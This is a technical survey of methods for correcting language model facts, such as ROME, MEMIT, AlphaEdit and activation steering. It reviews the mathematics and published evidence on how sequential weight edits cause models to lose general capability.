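# Correcting language models without forgetting: do activation-level interventions preserve general capability?

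## Correcting a language model and what counts as forgetting

A large language model continues text by giving every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word) a probability based on the text so far. The software around it picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Such models often give wrong answers because their training text was wrong, lacked the relevant information or is now out of date. Training a new model to fix a handful of answers would cost far too much, so researchers look for ways to correct the existing one. Some methods change the model permanently, while others leave it unchanged and alter its computation as it answers. With any of these methods, fixing one answer may spoil others.

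A language model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and they stay fixed while it answers. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input.

### One prompt through one layer

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) follows the prompt "Elon Musk was born in" through GPT-2 XL, a small, old model that researchers still like because it runs on almost any hardware. The model turns each token into a vector of 1,600 numbers and passes the vectors through 48 layers. Each layer adds to every vector, and the running total is usually called the residual stream.

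A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between positions in the text, so that the vector sitting at the word "in" can pick up that the sentence is about Musk. The feed-forward block, also called an MLP, then works on each position by itself. If $x$ is the vector that arrives, the block computes

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = W_{\mathrm{down}} \cdot f(W_{\mathrm{up}}^{\top} \cdot x)$$

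and adds the result to the stream. $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ and $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ are tables of weights, and $f$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The formula is easier to read one column at a time. The block compares $x$ with a column of $W_{\mathrm{up}}$ by multiplying the two entry by entry and summing, then puts the sum through $f$. Out comes a single number, the activation of one neuron. GPT-2 XL has 6,400 neurons per layer. Each activation scales the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{down}}$, and the 6,400 scaled columns add up to the block's output. A neuron, then, detects one pattern in the stream and writes one fixed vector back into it, strongly or weakly depending on how well the pattern matched.

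The answer can build up over several layers. A researcher can apply the model's final token-scoring matrix to the stream at any depth to see which token the model would output if it stopped there. For the Musk prompt, the first hint of South Africa appears at layer 39, where "Cape" (probably the start of "Cape Town") ranks eighth. "South" ranks first at layer 42.

### Four ways to change the answer

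Suppose someone wants the model to output "Germany" instead. Editing researchers often use false facts like this one on purpose, so they can be sure the model had not already learned the answer.

Fine-tuning resumes training on examples of the wanted answer. It shifts weights in small steps, often all of them, until the answer becomes likely.

A weight edit is a lasting change to selected weights to correct a fact or behaviour. Benz and colleagues used ROME, a widely studied method that rewrites $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ in one layer so that the activation pattern for "Elon Musk" yields a different output. After the edit at layer 17, the model answered "Germany", which ranked first from layer 24 onwards. In the unedited model, terms related to South Africa had appeared only in much later layers.

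An activation-level intervention changes a model's activations during inference (while the model is answering) and leaves its stored weights unchanged. The simplest kind sets one neuron's activation to zero or raises it to the highest value in its layer. A common alternative is a steering vector, a fixed direction added to a layer's activations to shift the model's behaviour. The intervention strength is the factor that multiplies the vector or the perturbation.

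Prompting puts the right fact into the input without changing the model's weights or intervening in its computation. It can work very well. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) asked an openly available Qwen3 model about invented facts. Under lenient grading, it answered 4% of questions correctly unaided and 91% with the fact in the prompt.

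*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes fine-tuning, prompting and steering with the image of a traveller crossing a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting changes where the traveller starts, and steering pushes the traveller sideways along the way.

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of existing abilities caused by learning or correcting something else. The idea goes back to McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, and to work by Roger Ratcliff a year later. French (1999), in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*, describes their best-known experiment. A small network learned the 17 "ones" sums, from 1+1 up to 9+1 and 1+9, until it got them all right. It then began learning the 17 "twos" sums. Its score on the ones dropped from 100%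 to 20% within five learning trials and to 1% within ten, and by the fifteenth it got none right. People who learn a second list of word pairs also forget some of the first, but gradually. According to *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), this contrast led McCloskey and Cohen to the word "catastrophic".

French put the blame on the feature that makes networks useful, namely that one shared set of weights holds everything. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, give the same diagnosis in terms of tasks. A network that has learned task A and now trains on task B will change weights that A depended on, because nothing in the objective for B protects them. Their remedy, elastic weight consolidation, adds a penalty for moving each weight $w_i$ away from $a_i$, the value it had after task A. Training then minimizes

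$$E_B + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_i F_i \, (w_i - a_i)^2$$

Here $E_B$ is the error on task B, $F_i$ estimates how important weight $i$ was for task A, and $\lambda$ sets how much task A counts overall. The penalty keeps the important weights close to their values after task A and lets the others change more freely.

A network that fails a test may still retain some of the old knowledge. French reports that some networks that seemed to have lost everything could relearn it very quickly, though later work found cases where networks could not. O'Neill and colleagues found something similar in current models. They looked at 54 cases in which a model, after later training, failed every question about a fact it had once learned. In the median case, the model kept 69% of the increase in probability that learning had given to the sentence stating the fact. This retained knowledge matters to anyone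 hoping to recover it, but the user still gets the wrong answer, and general capability depends on the answers a model gives.

### Reliability, generalization and locality

Researchers who edit models usually run three tests, for which *Editing Large Language Models* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard definitions. An edit consists of an input $x_e$ and a wanted answer $y_e$. Its scope, $I(x_e, y_e)$, includes inputs that ask the same thing in other words, while $O(x_e, y_e)$ contains unrelated inputs. The ideal edited model gives $y_e$ for every input in $I$ and the original model's output for every input in $O$.

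Suppose a model completes "The president of the United States is" with Donald Trump, and an edit is meant to change the answer to Joe Biden. Reliability is the rate at which the edited model gives the new answer to that exact prompt, and generalization is the rate at which it does so for rephrasings. Locality is the share of unrelated inputs for which the edited model gives the same answer as the original model. Locality doesn't measure accuracy, so a wrong answer to an unrelated input counts as a success if the edit leaves it unchanged.

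General capability means performance on tasks the correction was not meant to affect, such as reasoning, coding and following instructions. A locality test usually covers only a few short factual completions, so a high score does not prove that general capability is intact. Some papers nevertheless treat locality as a measure of general capability. *Learning to Edit Knowledge via Instruction-based Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (2026), for example, describes it as a test of "the general ability of the edited model". *CounterMoral* (2026), a study of editing models' moral judgements, tested locality on ten neighbouring prompts per edit. The standard locality score was identical in every comparison, so it could not be used for ranking.

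In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) show that locality scores can both miss damage to general capability and falsely indicate it. They made two separate single edits to GPT-2 XL and tested each edited model on PIQA, a two-choice test of physical common sense on which guessing scores 0.50 and the unedited model scores 0.71. One edit changed the maker of a product called Motion from Apple to Microsoft. Its locality was a perfect 1, but PIQA fell to 0.55 and perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose from 68 to 6,275. The other edit moved the headquarters of Vanderbilt University from Nashville to Toronto. Its locality was 0, but PIQA stayed at 0.71 and perplexity at 68. They argue that the scores mislead because the locality test samples too few unrelated inputs and because completing a token is too trivial a task to exercise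 most of what a model can do.

Locality and capability also diverge in average scores. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) reports both after 3,000 edits to Llama3-8B-Instruct, with capability averaged over five benchmarks that include school mathematics, general knowledge and translation. The unedited model scores 62 on capability. On ZsRE, a question-answering set, two recent editing methods, AlphaEdit and UltraEdit, end with nearly the same locality, 36 and 35, even though their capability scores are 35 and 61. On another set, CounterFact, UltraEdit's locality falls to 6 while its capability stays at 61.

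For this reason, some studies now measure general ability directly. *SCAN* (2026) lists it as a fourth score next to the usual three. In *Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models*, Gu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested edited models on eight tasks, including reasoning, summarization and sentiment analysis.

### Three losses under one word

"Forgetting" also covers losses that occur at different times. Lasting loss is capability that remains missing after the correction is removed. Active loss is capability that is missing only while an intervention is switched on. Cumulative loss grows as corrections accumulate, and may be too small to notice after any single correction.

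Reading glasses show how the first two differ. Someone who puts them on to read a menu sees the print sharply, but the far side of the restaurant is a blur until the glasses come off. The glasses do no lasting harm to the wearer's eyes, but they impair distance vision while they are worn. How much this matters depends on how often they are worn. A person who wears them only for menus hardly notices, whereas a person who keeps them on all day, because small print could turn up at any time, has blurred distance vision all day. For a model, the equivalent of putting the glasses on and taking them off is a gate, a rule that determines for each input or token whether an intervention is applied.

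In language models, a reversible correction can disturb unrelated answers far more than a permanent one. Yao and colleagues compared several methods, including IKE, which corrects a model through its prompt without changing any weights, and ROME, which edits the weights permanently. Deleting IKE's prompt restores the original behaviour. On CounterFact, with the six-billion-weight model GPT-J, IKE produced the wanted answer 99.6% of the time, about as often as ROME did. But its locality, the percentage of unrelated answers that stayed the same, was only 36, against 94 for ROME. The comparison slightly favours ROME, because the standard procedure tests each edit and rolls it back before making the next, so it doesn't measure cumulative loss.

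When Yao and colleagues let edits accumulate instead, ROME did well up to 10 edits but had degraded by 100. O'Neill and colleagues found that such a decline can be steep when they trained twenty invented facts into a model one after another. The final model could answer only 1% of questions about the earlier facts when each fact was taught as a single statement repeated in two formats, compared with 46% when each was taught through 24 varied examples. The difference came from how the later facts were taught. How the earlier fact was taught made no clear difference, which suggests that the model forgot because later training overwrote the fact, not because it had learned the fact weakly at first.

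Ostermann and colleagues draw a similar line when they list reversibility and specificity as separate criteria for judging methods of adapting a model. They say reversibility is rarely tested because it is usually obvious from how a method works whether its changes can be undone. Specificity, meaning how little a change affects unrelated behaviour, has to be measured. They warn that steering one attribute can disturb others because a model's internal representations overlap, and that steering vectors can interfere with one another. Losses might therefore accumulate if a hundred temporary corrections had to be active at once, though not if each were applied and removed separately.

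*LLM-CAS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the proposal under test here, rests on the hypothesis that temporary changes to neurons can correct a model's answers without permanent damage. If the stored weights are untouched and the change ends, the absence of lasting loss follows almost by definition. But the model could still lose capability while the change is active, or as corrections accumulate, and a permanent edit with few side effects could in principle do better on both.

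## How a permanent weight edit damages other abilities

Because all inputs share the same weights, editing one fact can disturb others, and how much depends on how the method chooses the new weights. The best-studied methods, ROME and its successor MEMIT, use an approach called locate-then-edit, which finds a layer that supplies the fact and rewrites its weights so that it supplies a different one. Both methods calculate the new weights with a short formula, which shows where the side effects come from.

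### From a fact to new weights

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They treat the table $W_{\mathrm{down}}$ (from here on $W$) as a store of keys and values. A key is the list of neuron activations going into the table, such as those at the last token of "Elon Musk", and a value is the vector that comes out.

To find which layer to edit, Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". They record every activation in the first, normal run. In the second, they add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually stops the model from answering "Seattle". In the third, they keep the noise but restore one recorded vector, at one layer and one token, and measure how much of the answer's probability returns. Averaged over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered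 the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 points. Feed-forward blocks accounted for more of the recovery at that token than attention did (6.6 points at their peak, against 1.6), so ROME edits a feed-forward block in the middle of the model.

ROME next builds the key, $k_*$, by putting 50 short random texts in front of the subject, running the model on each and averaging the activations at the subject's last token. This average should resemble the key that "Elon Musk" produces in any context. ROME then uses gradient descent to search for a value, $v_*$, that makes the model answer "Germany" when $v_*$ replaces the block's normal output. An extra term in the search discourages changes to how the model continues "Elon Musk is a", so that the model still describes Musk as the same kind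 of thing. Up to this point ROME has altered only activations, and the last step makes the change permanent.

That step looks for a new table $\hat W$ that returns $v_*$ for $k_*$ exactly, and otherwise keeps the old keys as close as possible to their old values. The answer is

$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*}$$

The first bracket is the difference between the output the edit needs and the layer's current output. The second factor controls which inputs receive this correction, and how strongly. The denominator scales the update so that the edited key gets the full correction. The matrix $C$ summarizes which keys ordinary text produces. Nobody has a list of everything a model learned in training, so Meng and colleagues estimate $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia. Multiplying by $C^{-1}$ turns the update away from directions that ordinary text uses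 heavily.

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the idea to thousands of facts at once with MEMIT. It minimizes a sum of errors, where $k_i$ is a key and $m_i$ the value it should return:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert \hat W k_i - m_i \rVert^2 \;+ \sum_{i=n+1}^{n+u} \lVert \hat W k_i - m_i \rVert^2$$

The first sum runs over the $n$ associations already in the layer and penalizes any change to them. The second runs over the $u$ new facts. The solution is an update

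$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top} (C_0 + K_1 K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

in which $K_1$ holds the new keys side by side, $R$ holds the gaps between wanted and current outputs, and $C_0$ is the Wikipedia estimate again, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$ that sets how much the old associations count. MEMIT also spreads the work over several layers. In GPT-J it edits layers 3 to 8, each taking a roughly equal share of the change. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) points out, the two methods pursue the same two aims, preserving old associations and memorizing new ones. ROME insists on the new fact exactly, whereas MEMIT will accept some error on it.

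### Two keys that overlap

A layer with two neurons and two outputs is enough to show the side effect. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let $C$ be the identity too. The key to edit is $(1, 0)$, and the edit should add $(1, 0)$ to its output. ROME's formula gives

$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\0 & 0\end{pmatrix}$$

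The edited key now returns $(2, 0)$, as intended. But the output for an unrelated key, $(0.6, 0.8)$, also changes, from $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(1.2, 0.8)$. The two keys overlap, with a dot product of 0.6, so the edit adds 60% of the correction to the unrelated key's output, an unintended shift of $(0.6, 0)$. Only a key at right angles to the edited one, such as $(0, 1)$, keeps its original output.

Real layers have far more dimensions, but still too few for every fact's key to be perpendicular to all the others. A GPT-2 XL layer has 6,400 neurons, so at most 6,400 keys can be mutually perpendicular, and the model has to handle many more inputs than that.

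The matrix $C$ reduces damage on common inputs but can increase it on inputs that the Wikipedia sample hardly contains. Suppose ordinary text produces the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ so often that it dominates $C$. The formula then chooses an update very close to $(1, 0)$ times the transpose of $(1, -0.75)$. The edited key still gets its full correction, and the shift at $(0.6, 0.8)$ nearly vanishes. But the key $(0, 1)$, which did not shift before, now shifts by about $(-0.75, 0)$, and the update as a whole is about a quarter larger.

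With the same two keys and $C_0$ equal to the identity, MEMIT makes only half the intended change, but it shifts the output for the unrelated key by 0.3 instead of 0.6.

Repeated edits accumulate because each one adds its own $\Delta$ to the same table. The formula also does little to protect earlier edits, because $C$ comes from a fixed sample of ordinary text and not from the facts already written. Editing in a batch works better because MEMIT balances all the new keys in one calculation. When Meng and colleagues wrote 10,000 ZsRE facts into GPT-J in one batch, MEMIT got 96.7% of the new answers right, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell only from 27.0% to 26.6%. ROME, applied 10,000 times in a row, got 21.0% of the new answers right, and accuracy on unrelated facts fell to 0.9%.

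### What the early tests found

The first papers on these methods tested facts and fluency, but mostly not reasoning, reading or arithmetic. Several groups began testing those abilities in early 2024.

Gu and colleagues ran four methods on GPT-2 XL and two seven-billion-weight models, LLaMA-1 and LLaMA-2, and tested the results on their eight tasks without giving the models worked examples. Besides ROME and MEMIT, they used MEND, which trains a second network to turn a fine-tuning step into a weight update, and KN, which looks for the neurons that contribute most to a fact and rewrites their weights. Scores under ROME fluctuated but generally fell as edits accumulated. MEND and MEMIT can edit many facts at once, and larger batches mostly did more harm. KN did by far the most damage. A single KN edit reduced LLaMA-1's scores to nearly zero on every task, even though it changed under 1% of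 the weights.

In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli (2024) applied CounterFact edits one after another to GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. About every ten edits, they tested the model on four language tasks, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same. With ROME, the damage came in two phases. At first the model slowly lost earlier edits and some of its skill at the tasks, while new edits still succeeded almost every time. Then, somewhere between 100 and 1,000 edits depending on the sample, a single edit made the model forget nearly all earlier edits and fail the tasks, and further edits became harder to make. With MEMIT, GPT-J went about 1,400 edits before this happened and forgot roughly a third as many earlier facts along the way.

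The ROME edits that destroyed a model did so even when Gupta and colleagues applied them first, to a fresh model. These "disabling edits" moved the layer's weights about 400 times as far as ordinary edits did. Yang and colleagues also found that single ROME edits on CounterFact could push perplexity above 1,000 in all three models they tried. Both groups seemed to have found facts that ROME could not edit safely.

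The cause was largely a programming fault. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, compared the released code with the formula and found that the code used the key averaged over random prefixes in some places and the key for the bare prompt in others. The denominator therefore multiplied two different vectors, and when they were nearly unrelated it was close to zero, which made the update enormous. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, independently found the same fault. In GPT-2 XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the edits that caused collapse and 9.6 for normal ones. Using the averaged key throughout reduced the worst perplexity from about 26,000 to 71, compared with 69 for the unedited model.

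Yang and colleagues also worked out why only some edits cause collapse. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, nearly all the edits that did so had a one-word subject at the very start of the prompt, including the edit to the maker of Motion that ruined GPT-2 XL. The first token has no earlier tokens to attend to, and its activations are unlike those of any later token. Llama models usually avoid collapse because their software puts a special marker before every input. When Yang and colleagues removed the marker, the Llama models collapsed too.

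The repaired code did not make ROME harmless. On the troublesome facts in GPT-2 XL, it left the model intact but wrote the new answer only 5% of the time, unless the test prompt also began with some random text. The version in *Rebuilding ROME* made 5,000 edits in sequence on GPT-J without a sudden collapse. But the neighbourhood score, which measures how often the model still prefers the right answer to the newly written one on related facts, was 60% afterwards, compared with 81% when each edit started from a fresh model. Gupta and colleagues say that gradual loss on other tasks continues at scale. The fault in the original code therefore explains much of the sudden collapse under ROME, but not the slow decline or MEMIT's collapse. The fact at which MEMIT broke GPT-J did no such harm when it was the first edit, which suggests that damage had accumulated over the earlier edits.

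*Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) provides the fullest counts. The table gives its results for Llama2-7B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, after sequential CounterFact edits. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%. PMET is another locate-then-edit method.

| Edits made | ROME | MEMIT | PMET | MEND | KN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
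| 0 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 45.9 |
| 10 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 0 |
| 20 | 44.2 | 45.8 | 45.9 | 45.8 | – |
| 50 | 27.0 | 45.7 | 45.9 | 45.9 | 0 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 44.3 | 45.9 | 45.8 | 0 |
| 500 | – | 0 | 45.6 | 45.8 | 0 |
| 1,000 | – | 0 | 45.7 | 45.7 | 0 |

Most methods preserved the model's other abilities below about 20 edits. After 50 ROME edits, the model scored close to what guessing would give. A score near zero is worse than guessing and means the model has stopped giving usable answers. After Li and colleagues made 10,000 sequential edits with ROME, MEMIT and PMET on several models, the models answered every prompt with an empty string or random characters.

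The programming fault probably did not cause ROME's failure here. Yang and colleagues found only 21 facts among CounterFact's 21,919 for which a single edit collapses Llama2-7B, so a random run of 100 edits would have about a 10% chance of including one. Mistral-7B, which resists those edits, also fell to zero by 100 edits. The mismatched keys may still have made ordinary edits somewhat worse.

A word problem in Li and colleagues' paper shows how the damage develops as edits accumulate. A program has 60 downloads in its first month, three times as many in the second and 30% fewer than that in the third, for a total of 366. Llama2-7B answers correctly both before editing and after ten ROME edits. After 50 ROME edits, it still writes readable sentences but answers 9. After 50 MEMIT edits, it answers 306, although its MMLU score has not changed. This is one question, but average scores show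 the same pattern later. After 100 MEMIT edits, MMLU has fallen by less than two points, while the solve rate on school mathematics has dropped from 14.4% to 9.9%. Li and colleagues conclude that editing hurts all abilities about equally, which seems too strong for the early stages.

The flat columns should also be read with caution. PMET left Llama2-7B's score flat through 1,000 edits but reduced Mistral-7B's to zero by 20. MEND looks harmless in the table, but *Perturbation-Restrained Sequential Model Editing* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found heavy losses on the same model within 20 MEND edits, using ZsRE facts. Gupta and colleagues found that MEND mostly failed to write new facts into GPT-J once several edits had accumulated. A method that writes nothing would also leave MMLU unchanged, and the table does not show how many edits succeeded. Failed edits may explain why the MEND results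 disagree, but nobody has shown that they do.

Results also conflict on whether larger models withstand editing better. Li and colleagues found that larger models in one family, up to 12 billion weights, degraded more slowly under ROME. Ma and colleagues found that 300 MEMIT edits barely affected GPT-2 XL but ruined two larger Llama models. None of these experiments used a model with more than 13 billion weights, so they are poor evidence about how a much larger model would respond.

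### Why the damage builds up

Gu and colleagues blame overfitting: the update fits the edited fact too closely and includes changes that aren't needed to store it. They measured how far ROME moved each weight in GPT-2 XL from its original value. After a single edit, 20% of the weights in the edited table had moved by more than 7.7%, and after 15 edits, 73% had. Large changes are not necessarily overfitted, however. Their remedy, RECT, provides better evidence. It keeps the 40% of each update with the largest relative changes and sets the rest to zero. The edited models retained over 94% of their success on the new facts and their rephrasings, and did better on most of the other tasks, though not reliably on sentiment analysis. The changes that RECT removes therefore contribute to the damage but add little to the model's ability to recall the new fact.

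A second explanation is the growth of the weights. In *Constraining Sequential Model Editing with Editing Anchor Compression*, Xu, Ma and colleagues (2025) added up the absolute values of the weights in the edited matrix of GPT-2 XL. After a run of ZsRE edits, the total had risen by 317% under ROME and 61% under MEMIT, while ordinary fine-tuning changed it by at most 0.27%. The more of ROME's update they removed, the closer the layer's outputs on an unrelated task came to those of the original model.

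Growth cannot be the whole explanation, though, because fine-tuning also causes forgetting, with hardly any growth. Gupta and colleagues tested a fine-tuning method that tightly limited how far the weights could move. Models edited this way lost earlier edits faster than models edited with ROME, and they steadily got worse at other tasks.

Ma and colleagues looked at the shape of the edited table as well as its size. A standard tool, singular value decomposition, splits a table of weights into separate channels. Each channel picks out one direction in the input, multiplies it by a number called a singular value, and writes the result along one direction in the output. The condition number is the largest singular value divided by the smallest:

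$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_{\max}}{\sigma_{\min}}$$

Ma and colleagues study how far a stored key would have to move after an edit to retrieve its old value. They prove an upper limit on that distance, which rises with the weight matrix's condition number $\kappa$, the ratio of its largest singular value to its smallest. A new edit can therefore disturb old associations more when $\kappa$ is high. In Llama2-7B, $\kappa$ rose slowly at first and then fast under ROME, MEMIT and MEND, and performance declined in a similar pattern. The smallest singular value barely changed, so nearly all of the rise came from the largest. Under MEMIT, the largest singular value of the accumulated updates was 7 after 10 edits, 23 after 100 and 935 after 200.

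The two-key example behaves in the same way. The original table has a condition number of 1, and one edit makes it 2. Repeat the edit ten times and the table becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}11 & 0\\0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

with a condition number of 11. The unrelated key $(0.6, 0.8)$ now returns $(6.6, 0.8)$, which points almost entirely along the direction of the edited fact. Later layers receive a strong signal about that fact whatever the input was.

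To test the idea, Ma and colleagues built PRUNE, which compresses any singular value of the accumulated updates that exceeds the largest one in the original weight matrix. After 100 MEMIT edits on Llama2-7B, the model scored close to zero on their tasks without PRUNE and stayed near its unedited level with it. With MEND, PRUNE only extended the safe range to about 20 edits. The MEMIT result shows that the oversized singular values cause much of the damage. It doesn't show that the condition number is responsible, because PRUNE also shrinks the update, and an upper limit on damage doesn't establish how much damage actually occurs.

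In the most recent explanation, the direction of a change matters most. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, rebuilt feed-forward tables in Llama3-8B from only their strongest channels. Channels holding 5% of the singular-value total were enough to recover about 63% of the model's original score on a set of language tasks. They then added random disturbances of equal overall size to different groups of channels. Disturbing the strongest channels caused a sharp drop, while disturbing the weakest did almost nothing. The comparison slightly favours their conclusion, because each group covers the same share of the total, so the strong groups contain fewer channels and each one is disturbed more. Even so, it is the only one of these experiments that keeps the size of the change fixed and varies which channels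 are changed.

Zhang and colleagues also tracked the strongest directions through 2,000 MEMIT edits, made in 20 rounds of 100. The directions gradually rotated until, by the last round, they were almost at right angles to their original positions. General ability held up for about ten rounds, then fell rapidly and was almost gone by the twentieth. The timing does not match perfectly, because their summary measure of how well the strong channels as a whole had survived dropped sharply only after about round 15, when performance had already fallen considerably.

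Growth in one direction can also cause this kind of rotation. In a variant of the two-key example, the original table multiplies $(1, 0)$ by 1 and $(0, 1)$ by 3, so its strongest direction is $(0, 1)$. Ten edits along $(1, 0)$ raise the first multiplier to 11, and the strongest direction becomes $(1, 0)$, at a right angle to the old one. The table still multiplies $(0, 1)$ by 3, but that direction is now the second strongest.

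Growth, a rising condition number and rotation are mostly different measurements of one process, in which repeated edits concentrate large changes in a few directions of a weight matrix that the whole model shares. A remedy aimed at one tends to reduce the others, so comparing remedies can't easily separate their effects. When Zhang and colleagues filtered out the parts of each MEMIT update that touched the strongest channels, the size of an edited layer in GPT-J rose only from 106 to 163 over 10,000 edits, compared with 20,947 without the filter. The update formula suggests one reason for the growth without the filter. Each update is proportional to the gap between the output required by the edit and the output the layer gives, so damage that widens the gap for the next fact also makes the next update larger. None of these studies tests that feedback directly.

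Overfitting is a proposed explanation for why each update changes more than its fact requires, and it is consistent with all three measurements. The equal-size disturbances and the capped fine-tuning both suggest that limiting the size of an update removes only part of the risk. Later methods, such as AlphaEdit, therefore also restrict the direction of an update.

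## How far newer weight edits prevent the damage

The argument for correcting a model temporarily depends on the assumption that permanent edits make it forget. That assumption was fair for ROME and MEMIT, because long runs of edits ruined most of the models researchers tried. Several newer editing methods have kept models largely intact through thousands of edits, but in other recent experiments models still collapsed within a few hundred.

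### Projecting the update away from old knowledge

Junfeng Fang and colleagues introduced AlphaEdit in 2025, and much of the later work extends it or uses it for comparison. MEMIT balances errors on old facts against errors on new ones, whereas AlphaEdit tries to prevent any errors on old facts. It gathers keys from ordinary text into a matrix $K_0$ and looks for directions orthogonal to all of them, known as their null space. A projection matrix $P$ then removes the part of any key that lies outside the null space, so that $PK_0 = 0$. If the update is applied only to projected keys, the layer's outputs for the old keys cannot change, however large the update is.

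Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, give the resulting update as

$$\Delta = R K_1^{\top} P \,(K_p K_p^{\top} P + K_1 K_1^{\top} P + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

As in MEMIT, $K_1$ holds the new keys and $R$ holds the differences between the wanted and current outputs. $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which AlphaEdit protects with a penalty rather than the projection. The term $\lambda I$ keeps the update small.

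In the two-key example, suppose the edit must not change the output for the key $(0.6, 0.8)$. The update can then respond only to the direction perpendicular to that key, $(0.8, -0.6)$. If $\lambda$ is negligible, the result is $(1, 0)$ times the transpose of $(1, -0.75)$, the update that ROME's formula approached when $(0.6, 0.8)$ dominated ordinary text. AlphaEdit reaches this update exactly, so the protected key's output does not change. The drawbacks are the same as before, since the update's norm rises from 1 to 1.25 and keys missing from the sample, such as $(0, 1)$, get no protection. If the two keys had overlapped by 0.99 instead of 0.6, the norm would have been about 7.

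A larger $\lambda$ shrinks the update but leaves part of the new fact unwritten. With $\lambda = 1$, the edit in the example writes only 39% of the intended change, compared with 50% without the projection. *MetaKE* (Liu, Gao and Wu, 2026) proves that in a simplified model of a single edit, the written share is $\rho/(1+\rho)$, where $\rho$ measures how strongly the new key still registers once the constraints apply. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.64, which gives the 39%. Across 500 sampled ZsRE edits, the 95th percentile of $\rho$ was about 49 times the 5th percentile, while on CounterFact the ratio was four or five. The same $\lambda$ can therefore suit one fact and leave another only partly written.

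### Why the null space leaks

*BetaEdit* (Liu, Liu and Li, 2026) points out that a real model has no null space of this kind, because ordinary text typically uses every direction in a layer at least slightly. Any update therefore changes how the layer processes some of that text. AlphaEdit treats a direction as unused if its singular value, which measures how heavily the sampled keys use it, falls below a cutoff such as 0.02.

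Suppose the sample in the two-key example also contains one small key, $(0.08, -0.06)$. It contributes 0.01 along the supposedly free direction, which is below the cutoff, so the projection ignores it. The edit then shifts the key's output by $(0.125, 0)$, which is longer than the original output, whose length is 0.1. One shift of this size may not matter to later layers, but if each of the next nine edits adds the same shift, the total is over twelve times the length of the original output.

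Liu and colleagues measure this leakage directly, by running the sampled old keys through the edited layer and comparing the results with the original outputs $V_0$:

$$\lVert (W + \Delta) K_0 - V_0 \rVert_F$$

Over 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B, leakage under AlphaEdit grew steadily, though it would have stayed at zero if the null space were exact. It often exceeded the leakage under MEMIT, which does not guarantee perfect preservation.

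Their own editor, BetaEdit, changes AlphaEdit in two ways. It restores the penalty on changes to old outputs, which AlphaEdit had dropped as unnecessary, and applies it within the allowed directions. It also adds the keys of earlier edits to the protected set and recomputes the projection every 1,000 edits. Liu and colleagues prove that penalizing interference with past edits also keeps the total change to the weights smaller, provided the edits don't conflict. Doubling MEMIT's penalty on changes to old knowledge reduced the drift somewhat too, but MEMIT then wrote notably fewer new facts.

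BetaEdit wrote CounterFact facts into Llama3-8B one at a time. After 5,000 edits, the model gave the new answer 89% of the time and scored 59 on MMLU. With either of the two changes removed, it gave the new answer 0% of the time and scored 10 on MMLU. The MMLU score here is an F1 score, and a model that answers every question with the same letter gets about 10. After 10,000 edits with both changes in place, the model gave the new answer 73% of the time and scored 57 on MMLU.

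### AlphaEdit at 10,000 edits

The original AlphaEdit experiments stopped at 3,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan reran them with the released code, in batches of 100, and continued to 10,000. Up to 3,000 edits, general abilities held steady, as originally claimed. In Llama3-8B, several abilities began to decline between 5,000 and 7,000 edits. By 10,000, its MMLU score had fallen from about 60 to nearly 10, and its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, had fallen from over 80 to under 10. Its ability to refuse unsafe requests while answering harmless ones also dropped sharply after about 5,000 edits.

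Suresh and Hariharan call this a gradual decline rather than a catastrophic collapse, because no model fell abruptly to near zero as models do under ROME or MEMIT. The decline was gradual, but Llama3-8B's MMLU score ended around 10, which a model can get by repeating one letter, so it had lost nearly everything the test could detect. GPT-J and GPT-2 XL declined less.

AlphaEdit also failed on some models well before 10,000 edits. After 2,000 ZsRE edits, Gemma2-2B gave under 1% of the new answers, fewer than before editing. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, which may distort the change AlphaEdit calculated. The same number of edits caused few problems in Qwen2.5-3B.

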